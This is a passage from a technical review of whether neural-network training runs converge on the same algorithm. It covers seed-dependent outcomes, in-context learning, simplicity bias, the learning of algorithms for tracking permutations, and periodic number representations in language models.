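*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) tested how the data affect the distribution of outcomes across seeds. It repeated the question task with 80 seeds per setting and twice as many training steps. When 10% of the copied statements were center-embedded, the seeds split into one cluster at 0% and another at 80% to 100%. Both clusters remained when all the statements were center-embedded.

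The researchers suggest that even this training set may have lacked diversity. Another reason could be that no number of copied statements can rule out the linear rule for questions. The result also shows a weakness in Qin and colleagues' measure of commitment. They counted a run as committed if it scored above 95% or below 5%, so a set of runs split evenly between the two rules would have counted as fully committed.

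Larger networks diverged more clearly. When 90% of the statements were center-embedded, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, while most six-layer networks reached 100% and others scored 0%. The six-layer networks consistently followed one rule or the other, which the three-layer networks apparently lacked the capacity to do.

Training runs on addition problems also formed clusters. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size. No run did well on the longer numbers when the network had fewer than three layers or fewer than two attention heads per layer. At three layers or two heads, a separate cluster of successful runs appeared, and its share grew gradually as the networks got larger. Someone who trained only one network of each size might see a sudden jump in ability when what changed was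 the probability of success.

Their largest experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with about half a billion weights. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 80 runs scored almost zero. At 10%, one cluster of runs still scored almost zero, while another scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. With a model three times as large, every run reached that level when questions made up only 10% of the data.

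The two clusters here differed mainly in whether the model had learned to give an answer in the required format. They are weaker evidence of rival algorithms than the clusters in the question task, where models in both clusters had solved the training task perfectly. The clusters here also appeared in the loss on the test questions, so they weren't a side effect of marking answers simply right or wrong. The loss on the training text, however, formed a single smooth peak.

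### Memorizing tasks or learning a general method

Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input without changing their weights, an ability called *in-context learning*. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied how this ability depends on the number of tasks in the training data. Each task was a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. A transformer read up to 16 examples $(x, y)$, where $y$ was $w\cdot x$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and predicted each $y$ from the examples before it. The training tasks came from a fixed set of $M$ tasks.

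A network could memorize the $M$ vectors and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

Alternatively, it could use *ridge regression*, which calculates a vector directly from the examples and works for any task:

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

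where the rows of $X$ are the example inputs and $y$ lists their outputs. Suppose each $w$ is a single number, the training tasks are 1 and 3, and a new task is 2.5. Given enough examples, the memorizing method settles on 3, the closest task it knows, while ridge regression approaches 2.5.

Longer training favoured memorizing only below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, even though memorizing gives the lowest possible training loss for any $M$. Above the threshold, more training examples per task made the transformer's predictions more like ridge regression. For smaller transformers, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and extra layers raised it in the smaller networks, which suggests that memorizing many tasks takes more capacity than training readily provides. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds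 a similar contrast in a simplified model, where the error on new tasks rises during training with 10 training tasks and falls with 100.

The general method may not last. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds that transformers above the threshold also kept getting closer to the memorizing method, and argues that they would probably switch to it eventually, though perhaps only after very long training.

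Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ random processes in which each symbol depends only on the previous one, and found evidence of two thresholds in $K$. Below the lower threshold, the network memorizes the processes. Between the two, it first learns a general method and later replaces it with memorization. Above the upper threshold, it should keep the general method indefinitely. The lower threshold depends on whether the circuit for memorization or the one for the general method forms faster, and the upper threshold depends on how many processes the network can store. The upper threshold is less certain because they inferred it from how long the general method lasted at smaller values of $K$.

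They also traced the circuits, so the evidence for different algorithms here goes beyond outputs. The general circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and counts which symbols followed. The memorizing circuit summarizes the whole sequence to identify the process, then retrieves the probabilities stored for that process.

The range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks and varied the range of directions the tasks came from. The models could handle tasks almost opposite to the training tasks only when that range reached about 120°, regardless of the network's depth. Many tasks from a narrow range were not enough to determine the wider rule.

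### When diversity makes runs agree

More diverse data make runs converge most reliably when the data contradict one of the rules. A training question like "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" would contradict the linear rule. Extra requirements can have the same effect, as in the harder tasks for recurrent networks.

Diversity can also help without contradicting a shortcut, by making the shortcut harder to learn. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), models trained on strongly biased data could either learn a rule or memorize which role each token usually played. The test reversed those roles. When each token's role had been completely predictable during training, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed the test, but models with a larger vocabulary passed, even though the shortcut had been just as reliable. A larger vocabulary adds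 token roles to memorize but leaves the rule unchanged, much as extra training examples make memorization harder in Varma and colleagues' account of grokking.

An explicit instruction can resolve the ambiguity too. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) repeated a reinforcement learning run, which rewarded a language model for good answers. Nothing in this training specified when to use the phrase "Thanks for the question", and its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. The researchers then trained the model to use the phrase after one marker in the prompt and omit it after another. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300.

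### When it makes them disagree

Adding variety to the training data can also make runs diverge if it makes two rules more evenly matched. Qin and colleagues' networks usually learned the hierarchical rule from center-embedded statements, but when the data also included some right-branching statements, different runs learned different rules.

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) ran a more gradual test. They trained small language models on simple stories in which they had replaced "an" with "a" before vowels at different rates, so the text contained evidence for and against the usual rule. The scores below are for choosing "an" correctly at the end of training.

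| Evidence for the rule, per example against | Accuracy of three seeds | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 23.4 | 95%, 98%, 96% | 3 points |
| 0.92 | 76%, 69%, 55% | 21 points |
| 0.47 | 66%, 37%, 45% | 29 points |
| 0.32 | 28%, 13%, 47% | 34 points |
| 0.11 | 25%, 7%, 8% | 18 points |
| 0 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 points |

The seeds disagreed most at intermediate ratios, with a peak when only about a quarter of the evidence supported the rule. Equal amounts of evidence therefore don't necessarily make a model equally likely to learn either rule. Three seeds are too few to locate the peak precisely, and seeds can't differ much when their scores are all close to 0% or all close to 100%. Unlike in the question task, no single rule fits all the training text in this experiment.

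Disagreement also appears where a rule is barely learnable. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) trained networks to generate data that obey a parity rule, which is about whether a group of binary values contains an odd or even number of ones. With groups of four, all the runs learned the rule at nearly the same time. With groups of six and 4,096 training examples, two of three diffusion transformers (which generate data by removing noise step by step) learned the rule, while the third increasingly memorized the examples. With 65,536 examples, only one of three learned it. Three runs are again too few to tell whether the extra examples made success less likely, but the runs still disagreed.

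The effect of added diversity on convergence therefore depends on how diverse the data already are. Qin and colleagues could start with a few sentence structures and, by adding more, move their networks from stable memorization to disagreement between runs and then to a shared rule. If they had added only a few, the runs would have become less alike.

### Agreement on the test is weaker evidence

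Two runs that give different answers could still share most of their internal computation. For example, both might contain circuits for the linear and the hierarchical rule, with a different circuit dominating in each run. Runs that agree on every test sentence may also have used different methods, as the two XOR networks did to produce the same outputs on their four inputs.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied 270 transformers trained to recognise valid strings of parentheses. Every training string either was correctly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so comparing the two counts gave the same answers as checking the nesting. The test used strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of each parenthesis but in the wrong order.

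The trained networks formed three clusters. Networks in one cluster counted, and those in another checked the nesting. Those in the third, which was small, apparently used only the first symbol of the test strings, although that shortcut would have failed on the training data. These networks all had one layer and no weight decay. No one-layer network learned to check the nesting, while deeper networks could learn either counting or nesting, depending on their settings and seed. Weight decay made the runs more consistent, but it favoured nesting in two-layer networks and counting in three-layer ones.

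Networks that checked the nesting used attention in different ways. Some had heads that attended most to *violations*, the positions by which more parentheses had closed than opened. A more common type of head switched between violations and the other positions, depending on how the string ended. Both types predicted that a network would check the nesting. But when Li and colleagues forced every head to attend evenly to all earlier positions, networks with the first type got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, while networks with the switching type got better.

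This doesn't quite prove that the networks used different algorithms. The switching heads interfered with the nesting rule, so another part of those networks must have carried it out, and both groups could share that part. Gibson and colleagues' work makes the possibility of different algorithms more concrete. In a simplified model, the circuit design that memorizes known processes could also predict new ones optimally under certain architectural conditions. A transformer could then get the same, best possible score on new sequences either by looking up earlier occurrences of a symbol or by summarising the whole sequence.

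## Simplicity bias and the two algorithms for tracking permutations

Many researchers expect a network to learn the simpler of two rules that fit the training data equally well. They call this tendency *simplicity bias*, but they use the term for three separate claims. The first is that random weights produce simple functions more often than complex ones, the second is that training picks up simple patterns before complex ones, and the third is that training ends at the simplest solution that fits the data. One claim can be true when another is false, and they have different implications for whether runs converge on one algorithm.

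### Functions from random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested the first claim without training anything. They repeatedly drew random weights for a network with seven inputs and one output, all 0 or 1, and recorded which function each draw gave. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If all were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and the common ones all had a list of 128 outputs that compresses well. An argument from information theory gives an upper limit on a function's probability,

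$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is an estimate of the function's complexity in bits, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the network.

Suppose that training picks at random among the weight settings that fit the data, that only two solutions fit, that both are close to the limit, and that $a=1$. If one solution is a single bit simpler, two-thirds of runs find it, and two runs find the same solution 56% of the time. If it is five bits simpler, 97% of runs find it, and two runs find the same solution 94% of the time. If the solutions are equally simple, the runs split evenly.

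Real training resembles picking at random from the networks that fit the training data, at least on small problems. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, then compared the labels each run gave to 100 test images. About 10³⁰ sets of labels were possible, but a few tens of them accounted for 90% of the runs. The same sets of labels were the most probable among random networks that fit the training images, according to a calculation that treats the network as infinitely wide. The average run mislabelled 1.88 of the test images, so two runs disagreed on fewer than four on average. This shows that the runs converged in behaviour, but not whether they learned the same algorithm.

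The bias has to be strong, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. As Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function's probability halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel. If it instead takes two extra bits to halve the probability, a 40-bit function is about a thousand times less likely than a 20-bit one, but there are a million times as many 40-bit functions. Runs would then mostly land on complex functions, and rarely on the same one.

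Mingard and colleagues weakened simplicity bias in a ten-layer tanh network by making its random starting weights larger. They trained it from 1,000 random starts on half of the 128 inputs. With large starting weights, the functions it learned were typically more complex than the target function. With smaller ones, the most common function was typically simpler than the target. Runs reached many different functions in both cases, since 2⁶⁴ functions fit the 64 training inputs. Simplicity bias narrows the range of outcomes, but not necessarily to one.

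### Early patterns and final solutions

The second claim is about the order of learning. *Position* (2026), a review of research on training dynamics, describes evidence that networks first use differences between the average inputs of each class, then how input values vary together, and only later finer statistics. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) extended this finding from artificial to real data. Language models likewise start by predicting common words and soon learn which words tend to follow others.

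If every run goes through the same stages, runs should be most alike early in training. Whether they stay alike depends partly on how the early patterns affect later learning. An early pattern can make later ones easier to learn. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) measures how much an ideal predictor could reduce its uncertainty about an answer by looking at only *k* of the inputs. For example, it can guess the OR of two random bits better than a coin flip without looking at either, because the answer is 1 in three cases out of four, but for XOR it has to look at both. The paper suggests that some rules are easier to learn because the network can build on these partial predictions.

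People also seem to learn simple rules on the way to fuller strategies. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), participants without a special curriculum tended to learn a simple rule first and its exceptions later. Of their transitions from the simple rule, 30.4% led to the full strategy, compared with 11.5% of transitions from other strategies.

A pattern learned early can also hinder later learning. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that a network may stay at one stage for so long that training ends before it learns the harder features. In Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks, the second attention layer apparently received little training signal once the first had solved the task. In such cases, small early differences between runs can determine which algorithm each one learns.

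The third claim is that networks eventually settle on the simplest solution. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data where every input feature was enough on its own to determine the answer, and the networks used only the simplest one. Their accuracy stayed perfect when all the other features were scrambled, but fell to about chance when the simplest one was. This held for several architectures, optimizers and kinds of starting weights. When one solution is this much simpler than the alternatives, runs should converge on it.

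*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proved a version of this for data that a straight boundary can separate. The network comes to depend mainly on one direction in the input, even if it could have used many complex features instead. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended the proof to some data that no straight boundary can separate. The two-weight network trained from tiny starting weights is another case, if "simple" means a small sum of absolute weights.

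Networks can also learn the simpler solution first and later replace it, like the transformers that began with a general method for in-context learning and then switched to memorizing their training tasks. Two runs that go through the same stages could therefore use different methods if they are stopped at different times.

### Simple by which measure?

All three claims depend on how simplicity is measured, and researchers measure it in many ways. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several measures that are not equivalent, including how rapidly a function oscillates and how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their measures correlated but differed in which regularities they could detect. A researcher who chooses the measure after seeing the result can nearly always find one that makes the solution the network learned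 look simple.

The bias towards simple functions also depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) measured networks with random weights in three ways and found that the bias depends on common components, such as ReLU and the connections that let a layer's input bypass it. ReLU networks kept the bias at any depth and with weights of any size, but other activation functions could weaken it, and networks built from waves could avoid it. How simple a function is can therefore depend on the architecture.

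*Position* raises a different possibility, that networks favour patterns that occur unusually often in the data, and that many of these patterns in natural data happen to be ones that simple statistics can describe. Explanations based on simplicity and on frequency would then give the same predictions for natural data, but their predictions could differ for artificial data.

The best reply to these objections is to fix the measure in advance and use it to make a forecast, as Mingard and colleagues did in their 2025 study. They combined the distribution of complexity in random networks with how well functions of each complexity tend to fit the training data. This let them predict the main features of the distribution of complexity across trained runs, for networks with strong and weak bias. They did not predict which function a given run would learn.

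Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predicted which of two rules a network would use. They treated learning as a way to compress the training labels. A rule $p$ has a fixed cost $L(p)$, the number of bits needed to describe it, and an extra cost $D(p)$ per example because its predictions are imperfect. For $N$ examples, the network should use the rule with the lowest

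$$L(p)+N\,D(p).$$

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.25 bits per example, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits, plus 0.05 per example. The shortcut takes fewer bits in total below 5,000 examples, and the better rule takes fewer above that.

To estimate $L(p)$ for a feature, they trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative and added up the excess error the networks made before learning it. A rule therefore counts as simple if this kind of network can learn it from few examples. The test used images of handwritten digits with three clues to whether a digit was above or below 5: its shape, its colour, and a small pattern at the edge of the image. For each version of the task, they calculated the dataset size at which the network should switch from one clue to another, then measured the size at which networks trained on all the clues switched. The predicted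 and measured sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

More data did not always lead to the better rule. It moved networks from colour to shape in one set of experiments, but in another it moved them from shape to the edge patterns, which would be useless in a new setting. Real networks also switched gradually, using a mixture of clues near the point where the theory predicts a sudden switch. Because the theory always selects the rule that best meets its criterion, it doesn't give the probability of each outcome when two rules meet it almost equally well, which is where one would expect runs to diverge.

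*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* does give odds, though not for separate runs. It estimates the complexity of memorizing and of the general method by compressing the code and data each one needs. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favour of memorizing are

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K,$$

where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the loss is with memorizing, and $\Delta K$ is its extra complexity, adjusted by an exponent $\beta$. The researchers fitted only α, β and γ, using a subset of the training conditions. The formula then predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly, including in conditions they had not used for fitting. Wider networks had a smaller β, so they penalized complexity less and memorized more.

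This comes close to a forecast made before training, but it still needs some trained networks to set the three constants. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) proposes a similar trade-off but measures complexity in transformers that have finished training. In both studies of in-context learning, one of the two methods is clearly more complex than the other. The odds describe the mix of the two methods in one network's outputs, so odds of 50% don't mean that half the runs will memorize.

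### Tracking permutations

A harder test is a task where two solutions fit the data perfectly and neither is obviously simpler. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies such a task. A language model reads a sequence of *permutations*, which are instructions for rearranging a set of objects, and after each one must give the objects' current order.

With three objects, the instruction 231 moves the object in first place to second, the one in second to third, and the one in third to first. Starting from ABC, four instructions give:

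| Instruction | Effect | New order | Parity so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | Swap the first two | BAC | odd |
| 231 | Move each one place right, and the last to the front | CBA | odd |
| 132 | Swap the last two | CAB | even |
| 213 | Swap the first two | ACB | odd |

The *parity* of a permutation is whether it takes an odd or an even number of swaps. The instruction 231 takes two swaps, so it is even, and the other three are odd. Counting the odd instructions is enough to find the parity of the final order. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders, leaving three of six here, or 60 of 120 with five objects.

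Li, Guo and Andreas trained models on a million sequences of 100 instructions for reordering three or five objects. Each model learned one of two methods for tracking the order. Both are faster than the most obvious method, which is to update the order one instruction at a time. A transformer would need about one layer per instruction to do that, far more than the models had.

In the *associative algorithm*, the model combines neighbouring instructions without first working out the order they lead to. In the example, 213 followed by 231 has the same effect as 321, and 132 followed by 213 has the same effect as 231. Combining these two results gives 132, which turns ABC into ACB. The first layer combines instructions in pairs, the second combines pairs into groups of four, and so on. If $h_{t,l}$ is what the model stores at position $t$ after layer $l$, then

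$$h_{t,l}=h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\;h_{t,\,l-1},$$

where the product means applying the first permutation and then the second. Seven layers are enough for 100 instructions.

In the *parity-associative algorithm*, the model computes the parity in its first few layers by counting odd instructions. It then uses a similar layer-by-layer combination to find the remaining information needed to identify the order. In the example, three odd instructions mean the answer must be BAC, CBA or ACB. If the model also computes that C is in the middle, only ACB is left.

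### Telling the algorithms apart

The patching test uses two sequences that differ only in their first instruction. The researchers run the model on the altered sequence, but at one layer they restore the original activity at every position up to a chosen point. They then measure how far the answer moves back toward the original.

In the associative algorithm, information about the first instruction moves along the sequence in steps that double in length. In the four-instruction example, it reaches the second position after one layer, so restoring the first two positions recovers the answer. After two layers it reaches the fourth position, and restoring the first two has no effect. In longer sequences, the stretch that has to be restored roughly doubles with each layer.

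A model that uses the parity-associative algorithm gives the same curve if the two first instructions have the same parity. If their parities differ, restoring part of the sequence after the early layers brings back everything about the answer except its parity, because parity information has already reached the final position. Averaging over both cases leaves a middle region where the original answer is only partly restored.

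| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Stretch to restore roughly doubles per layer | Same curve, plus a region where only the parity is wrong |
| Probe for parity | Fails before the final layer, and sometimes there too | Succeeds from an early layer |
| Probe for the full order | Accuracy rises roughly exponentially with depth | Accuracy rises roughly exponentially with depth |
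| Attention to odd instructions | No specialized heads | Specialized heads in early layers |
| Sequences longer than in training | Parity and order fail at the same length | Order fails before parity |

Patching and probing always agreed about which type a model was. The attention heads also differed between the two types. Li, Guo and Andreas scored each head by how often it attended significantly more to odd instructions than to even ones, across sequences of different lengths. With three objects, the highest-scoring head in a parity-associative model reached 90%, compared with 3% in an associative model. They note that passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a given algorithm.

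Models of the same type still differed in their representations. On three objects, parity-associative models stored the answer as a parity and one of three clusters, each containing one odd and one even order. The orders could be paired in several ways, such as by the position of C, and the pairing varied between models with no consistent pattern. This resembles the group-composition networks, where runs shared a general scheme but differed in its components. Only some associative models had a readable parity in their final layer.

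### Which runs learned which algorithm

Even runs that differed only in the order of their training examples could learn different algorithms. Li, Guo and Andreas then varied the architecture (GPT-2 or Pythia), the model size, the starting weights (pretrained on text or random) and the data order.

| Model and preparation | Algorithm learned for three objects |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained or from random weights | Roughly even split |
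| Pythia, pretrained | Mostly associative |
| Pythia, from random weights | Mostly parity-associative |
| Either family, random weights, then artificial documents with topics | Always associative |
| Either family, random weights, then parity training | Parity-associative |
| Pythia, pretrained, then parity training | Parity-associative |

Architecture and starting weights had the largest effects on which algorithm a run learned, while model size made little difference. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in several ways, including how they encode word position and whether attention and feedforward layers run in parallel, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The researchers classified the runs by their accuracy on sequences of different lengths after 10,000 training steps, because there were too many runs to repeat the full patching and probing.

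Runs could be classified early because their errors soon revealed which algorithm they were learning. Parity-associative models learned to give the right parity across all 100 positions before learning the full order. Associative models improved on both at the same time and tended to reach a lower loss sooner.

A side experiment trained five GPT-2 models on sequences of 10, 25, 50 and then 100 instructions. After training on length 25, all five worked perfectly up to that length. The two that became associative also worked at length 50 by then, but the three that became parity-associative did not. The researchers had hoped that short sequences would make parity less useful and push models towards the associative algorithm, but the gradual increase in length had no obvious effect on which algorithm the models learned.

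The choice of algorithm affects performance. Both kinds of model were accurate up to about their training length and then failed abruptly, but associative models generally handled longer sequences. In parity-associative models, the parity stayed correct beyond the length at which the full order failed, so the second stage failed first.

### Steering with an earlier task

The last three rows of the table come from experiments in which the models did another task first. In one, the model learned to report only whether the final order was odd or even before learning the full task. This led models trained from random weights to learn the parity-associative algorithm, and it consistently switched pretrained Pythia models to that algorithm from the associative one. Rewarding the model during training for making parity readable in an early layer had the same effect.

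The other experiment had the opposite effect. The researchers first trained models to predict the next permutation in documents of 100 permutations. Each document mixed four "topics" in different proportions, and each topic made some permutations more common than others. Afterwards, models of both families always learned the associative algorithm. A second set of topics gave the same result. Training on documents of random permutations, which had no pattern to learn, didn't change the proportion of models that learned each algorithm, so simply seeing permutations beforehand wasn't the cause. It is unclear what the models learned from the topics that led them away from parity.

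The parity experiment is good evidence that an early shortcut can determine what a network learns next. Once the model has the parity, it only has to learn what distinguishes orders with the same parity. Parity-associative models also learn parity first in ordinary runs, and the experiment makes it more plausible that learning parity first causes them to end up with that algorithm. The experiment doesn't explain why some ordinary runs learn parity first and others don't.

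### Did simplicity predict the choice?

Li, Guo and Andreas call parity easy to compute, and a transformer can indeed compute it in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. Tracking five objects is believed to require more layers as sequences get longer. By this measure parity is the simpler feature, and if the second claim is right, networks should learn it first.

But the number of layers an algorithm requires does not predict which one models learn when there are three objects. A model can then do the whole task with a fixed number of layers, because it only has to track the parity and a count of rotations. Ranking the algorithms by layers required would predict this method, but Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that any model used it.

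Parity isn't simple by other measures, but neither is the full order, so these measures don't clearly favour either algorithm. If the instructions are random, knowing 99 of 100 doesn't help predict the final parity, because the last one is equally likely to be odd or even. Parity therefore allows none of the partial predictions that *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* measures. It is also as sensitive as a function can be, since changing the parity of any one instruction changes the answer. The full order has the same two properties.

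Marty and colleagues used another possible measure of simplicity, ease of learning. Associative runs reached a low loss sooner, which might suggest that the associative algorithm is simpler. If so, under the third claim all the models should learn it, but most Pythia models trained from random weights learned the other algorithm. Comparing the runs' speeds also can't predict which algorithm a run will learn, because the comparison is made after the runs have settled on one.

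Marty and colleagues' theory could still accommodate the results. Both algorithms fit the training data, so the description length per example is about zero for each, and models should learn whichever algorithm is itself shorter to describe. They suggest that pretraining shortens the description of some rules, which could change which algorithm is shorter. That would fit the difference between pretrained and untrained Pythia models, and the effect of learning parity first. The even split in GPT-2 would mean that the two algorithms have descriptions of about the same length. But these lengths are inferred from the outcomes, so for now simplicity only describes the results and does not predict them.

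Their method could be used to test this. Researchers could train some copies of each starting model on parity alone and others on a version of the task that gives the parity away, then measure how many examples each copy needs to learn its task. Before running the full task, they could use those measurements to predict how often each algorithm will appear. Since the order of the examples can change which algorithm a run learns, even a very good measure of the starting model could only give the probability of each algorithm.

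## Number representations across pretrained language models

Pretraining on text changed which algorithm Pythia models learned for tracking permutations. It may also make different language models more alike, since they are trained on broadly similar text. Numbers are a good test of this because small networks trained on modular addition represent numbers on circles, where numbers with the same remainder share a position, and we can look for the same circles in language models.

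Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for this structure in the embeddings of number tokens. Many language models give each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token and vector. Much as Ding and colleagues measured the signal of each frequency, Fu and colleagues measured how strongly these vectors repeat at each period. Every pretrained model they examined had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The models included transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, newer recurrent models such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods for turning words into vectors.

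Fu and colleagues found the same peaks at 2, 5 and 10 when they replaced each number's vector with a count of how often the number occurs in the training text. The counts presumably peak there because people write round numbers more often. A peak in a model's embeddings could therefore reflect only how common each number is.

A stricter test is whether a linear classifier can read a number's remainder from its embedding. For remainders after division by $T$, Fu and colleagues scored the classifier with Cohen's kappa,

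$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T},$$

which they give as a percentage. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 100. With ten possible remainders, a score of 85 means that the classifier is right about 86.5% of the time.

### Why a peak is not enough

Fu and colleagues proved that embeddings can be strongly periodic and still fail this test. Their construction places each number on a line, at

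$$e(n)=A\,(n \bmod 10)+B\,\lfloor n/10\rfloor.$$

The first term depends only on the last digit, and the second only on the number of tens. With $A=5$ and $B=0.03$, the numbers 7, 17 and 997 are at 35, 35.03 and 37.97, and 8 is at 40. Numbers with the same last digit form a tight group, and nine cuts separate the ten groups.

With $B=31$, the number 10 is at position 31, 7 is at 35 and 11 is at 36, so the last digits are mixed along the whole line. A linear classifier can divide a line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit, and every long interval contains all ten digits in nearly equal numbers. The classifier's accuracy is therefore at best about 11%, barely better than guessing.

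The period-10 pattern is equally strong in both cases because its strength depends only on averages. Numbers ending in 8 are on average 5 units further along than numbers ending in 7, whatever the value of $B$. But the classifier has to classify individual numbers, and the larger $B$ spreads each group over about 3,000 units.

The theorem covers any period. If an embedding has no power at a period or its harmonics, all the remainders have the same average position, and logistic regression, the type of classifier used here, can't beat guessing. However much power the embedding has there, the classifier may still do little better than guessing. The theorem is about power rather than visible peaks. With $B=50$, the embedding is $5n$, which has the same power at period 10 but no peak, because neighbouring periods are just as strong.

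In embeddings with many dimensions, the classifier can choose the direction $v$ that best separates the groups. The quality of that direction is

$$\max_v\frac{v^\top S_B\,v}{v^\top S_W\,v},$$

where $S_B$ describes how far apart the groups' averages are and $S_W$ how widely the numbers in each group scatter around their own average. A strong periodic pattern is of little use to the classifier if the numbers also scatter widely in the same directions.

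### What made remainders readable

Fu and colleagues trained their own models on 10 billion tokens of educational web text to find out which ones meet the stricter test. Most had slightly over 300 million weights, and all used the Llama 3 tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The researchers compared two optimizers, AdamW and the newer Muon. The scores below are for remainders after division by 10.

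| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 | 72 |
| Gated DeltaNet (recent recurrent design) | 78 | 70 |
| Mamba-2 (recent recurrent design) | 77 | 80 |
| LSTM (older recurrent design) | not reported | about 0 |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best separating direction was about a hundred times worse. The LSTM was trained with AdamW, so the fair comparison is with the transformer's 72 rather than its 85. The LSTM also had only 232 million weights, though cutting it from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

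Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's score to 39 for division by 10 and to 85 for division by 2. This result and those for the two newer recurrent designs suggest that recurrence itself was not the obstacle. PPMI and word2vec, two older methods that build word vectors based on which words occur together, scored 27 and 29 on the same text.

Muon gave better scores for the transformer and Gated DeltaNet, while AdamW did better for Mamba-2. Fu and colleagues averaged over three seeds, but it is unclear whether these were separate training runs or only separate fits of the classifier. Differences of a few points could therefore come from the seed.

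The scores depend on how a model arranges numbers, not only on what information it has. A number's remainder after division by 10 determines its remainder after division by 5, yet the transformer scored 85 on the first and only 64 on the second. To find the remainder after division by 5, a linear classifier must group 2 with 7, which are on opposite sides of a circle of period 10.

Fu and colleagues also changed the training text, using the transformer and Muon each time:

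| Change to training | Score for division by 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 52 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

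The peaks survived every change, including the last, so number frequencies alone are enough to produce them. Readable remainders depended on several sources of information. Swapping the numbers kept number sequences realistic but broke their connection to the surrounding words, and this made remainders less readable than preventing numbers from interacting did. The surrounding words therefore seem to matter most, and nearby numbers add further information.

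Fu and colleagues further trained the original model and the one trained on text with random numbers on six- and nine-digit addition, and the original learned faster. But the readable remainders may not be the reason, because replacing numbers at random also removes everything else a model could learn about them from text.

Larger models with ordinary pretraining converged on the same small set of remainders. In eight models with between 124 million and 671 billion weights, the scores for division by 2, 5 and 10 were all above 98. Scores for other divisors varied between models. For division by 3, GPT-2 scored around zero, Llama-3.2-1B scored 34 and Mamba-2.8B scored 99. Only DeepSeek-V3, the largest, scored well for division by 7, at 84.

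### How tokenization constrains addition

The tokenizer can also determine whether runs converge when a network trains only on arithmetic. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on addition problems, with two seeds for each optimizer.

In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer cut into chunks of three. Both optimizers produced the same peaks and nearly perfect scores for division by 2, 5 and 10. In the other task, both inputs and the answer were below 1,000, so each was a single token. In that task, the peaks varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the scores stayed near zero.

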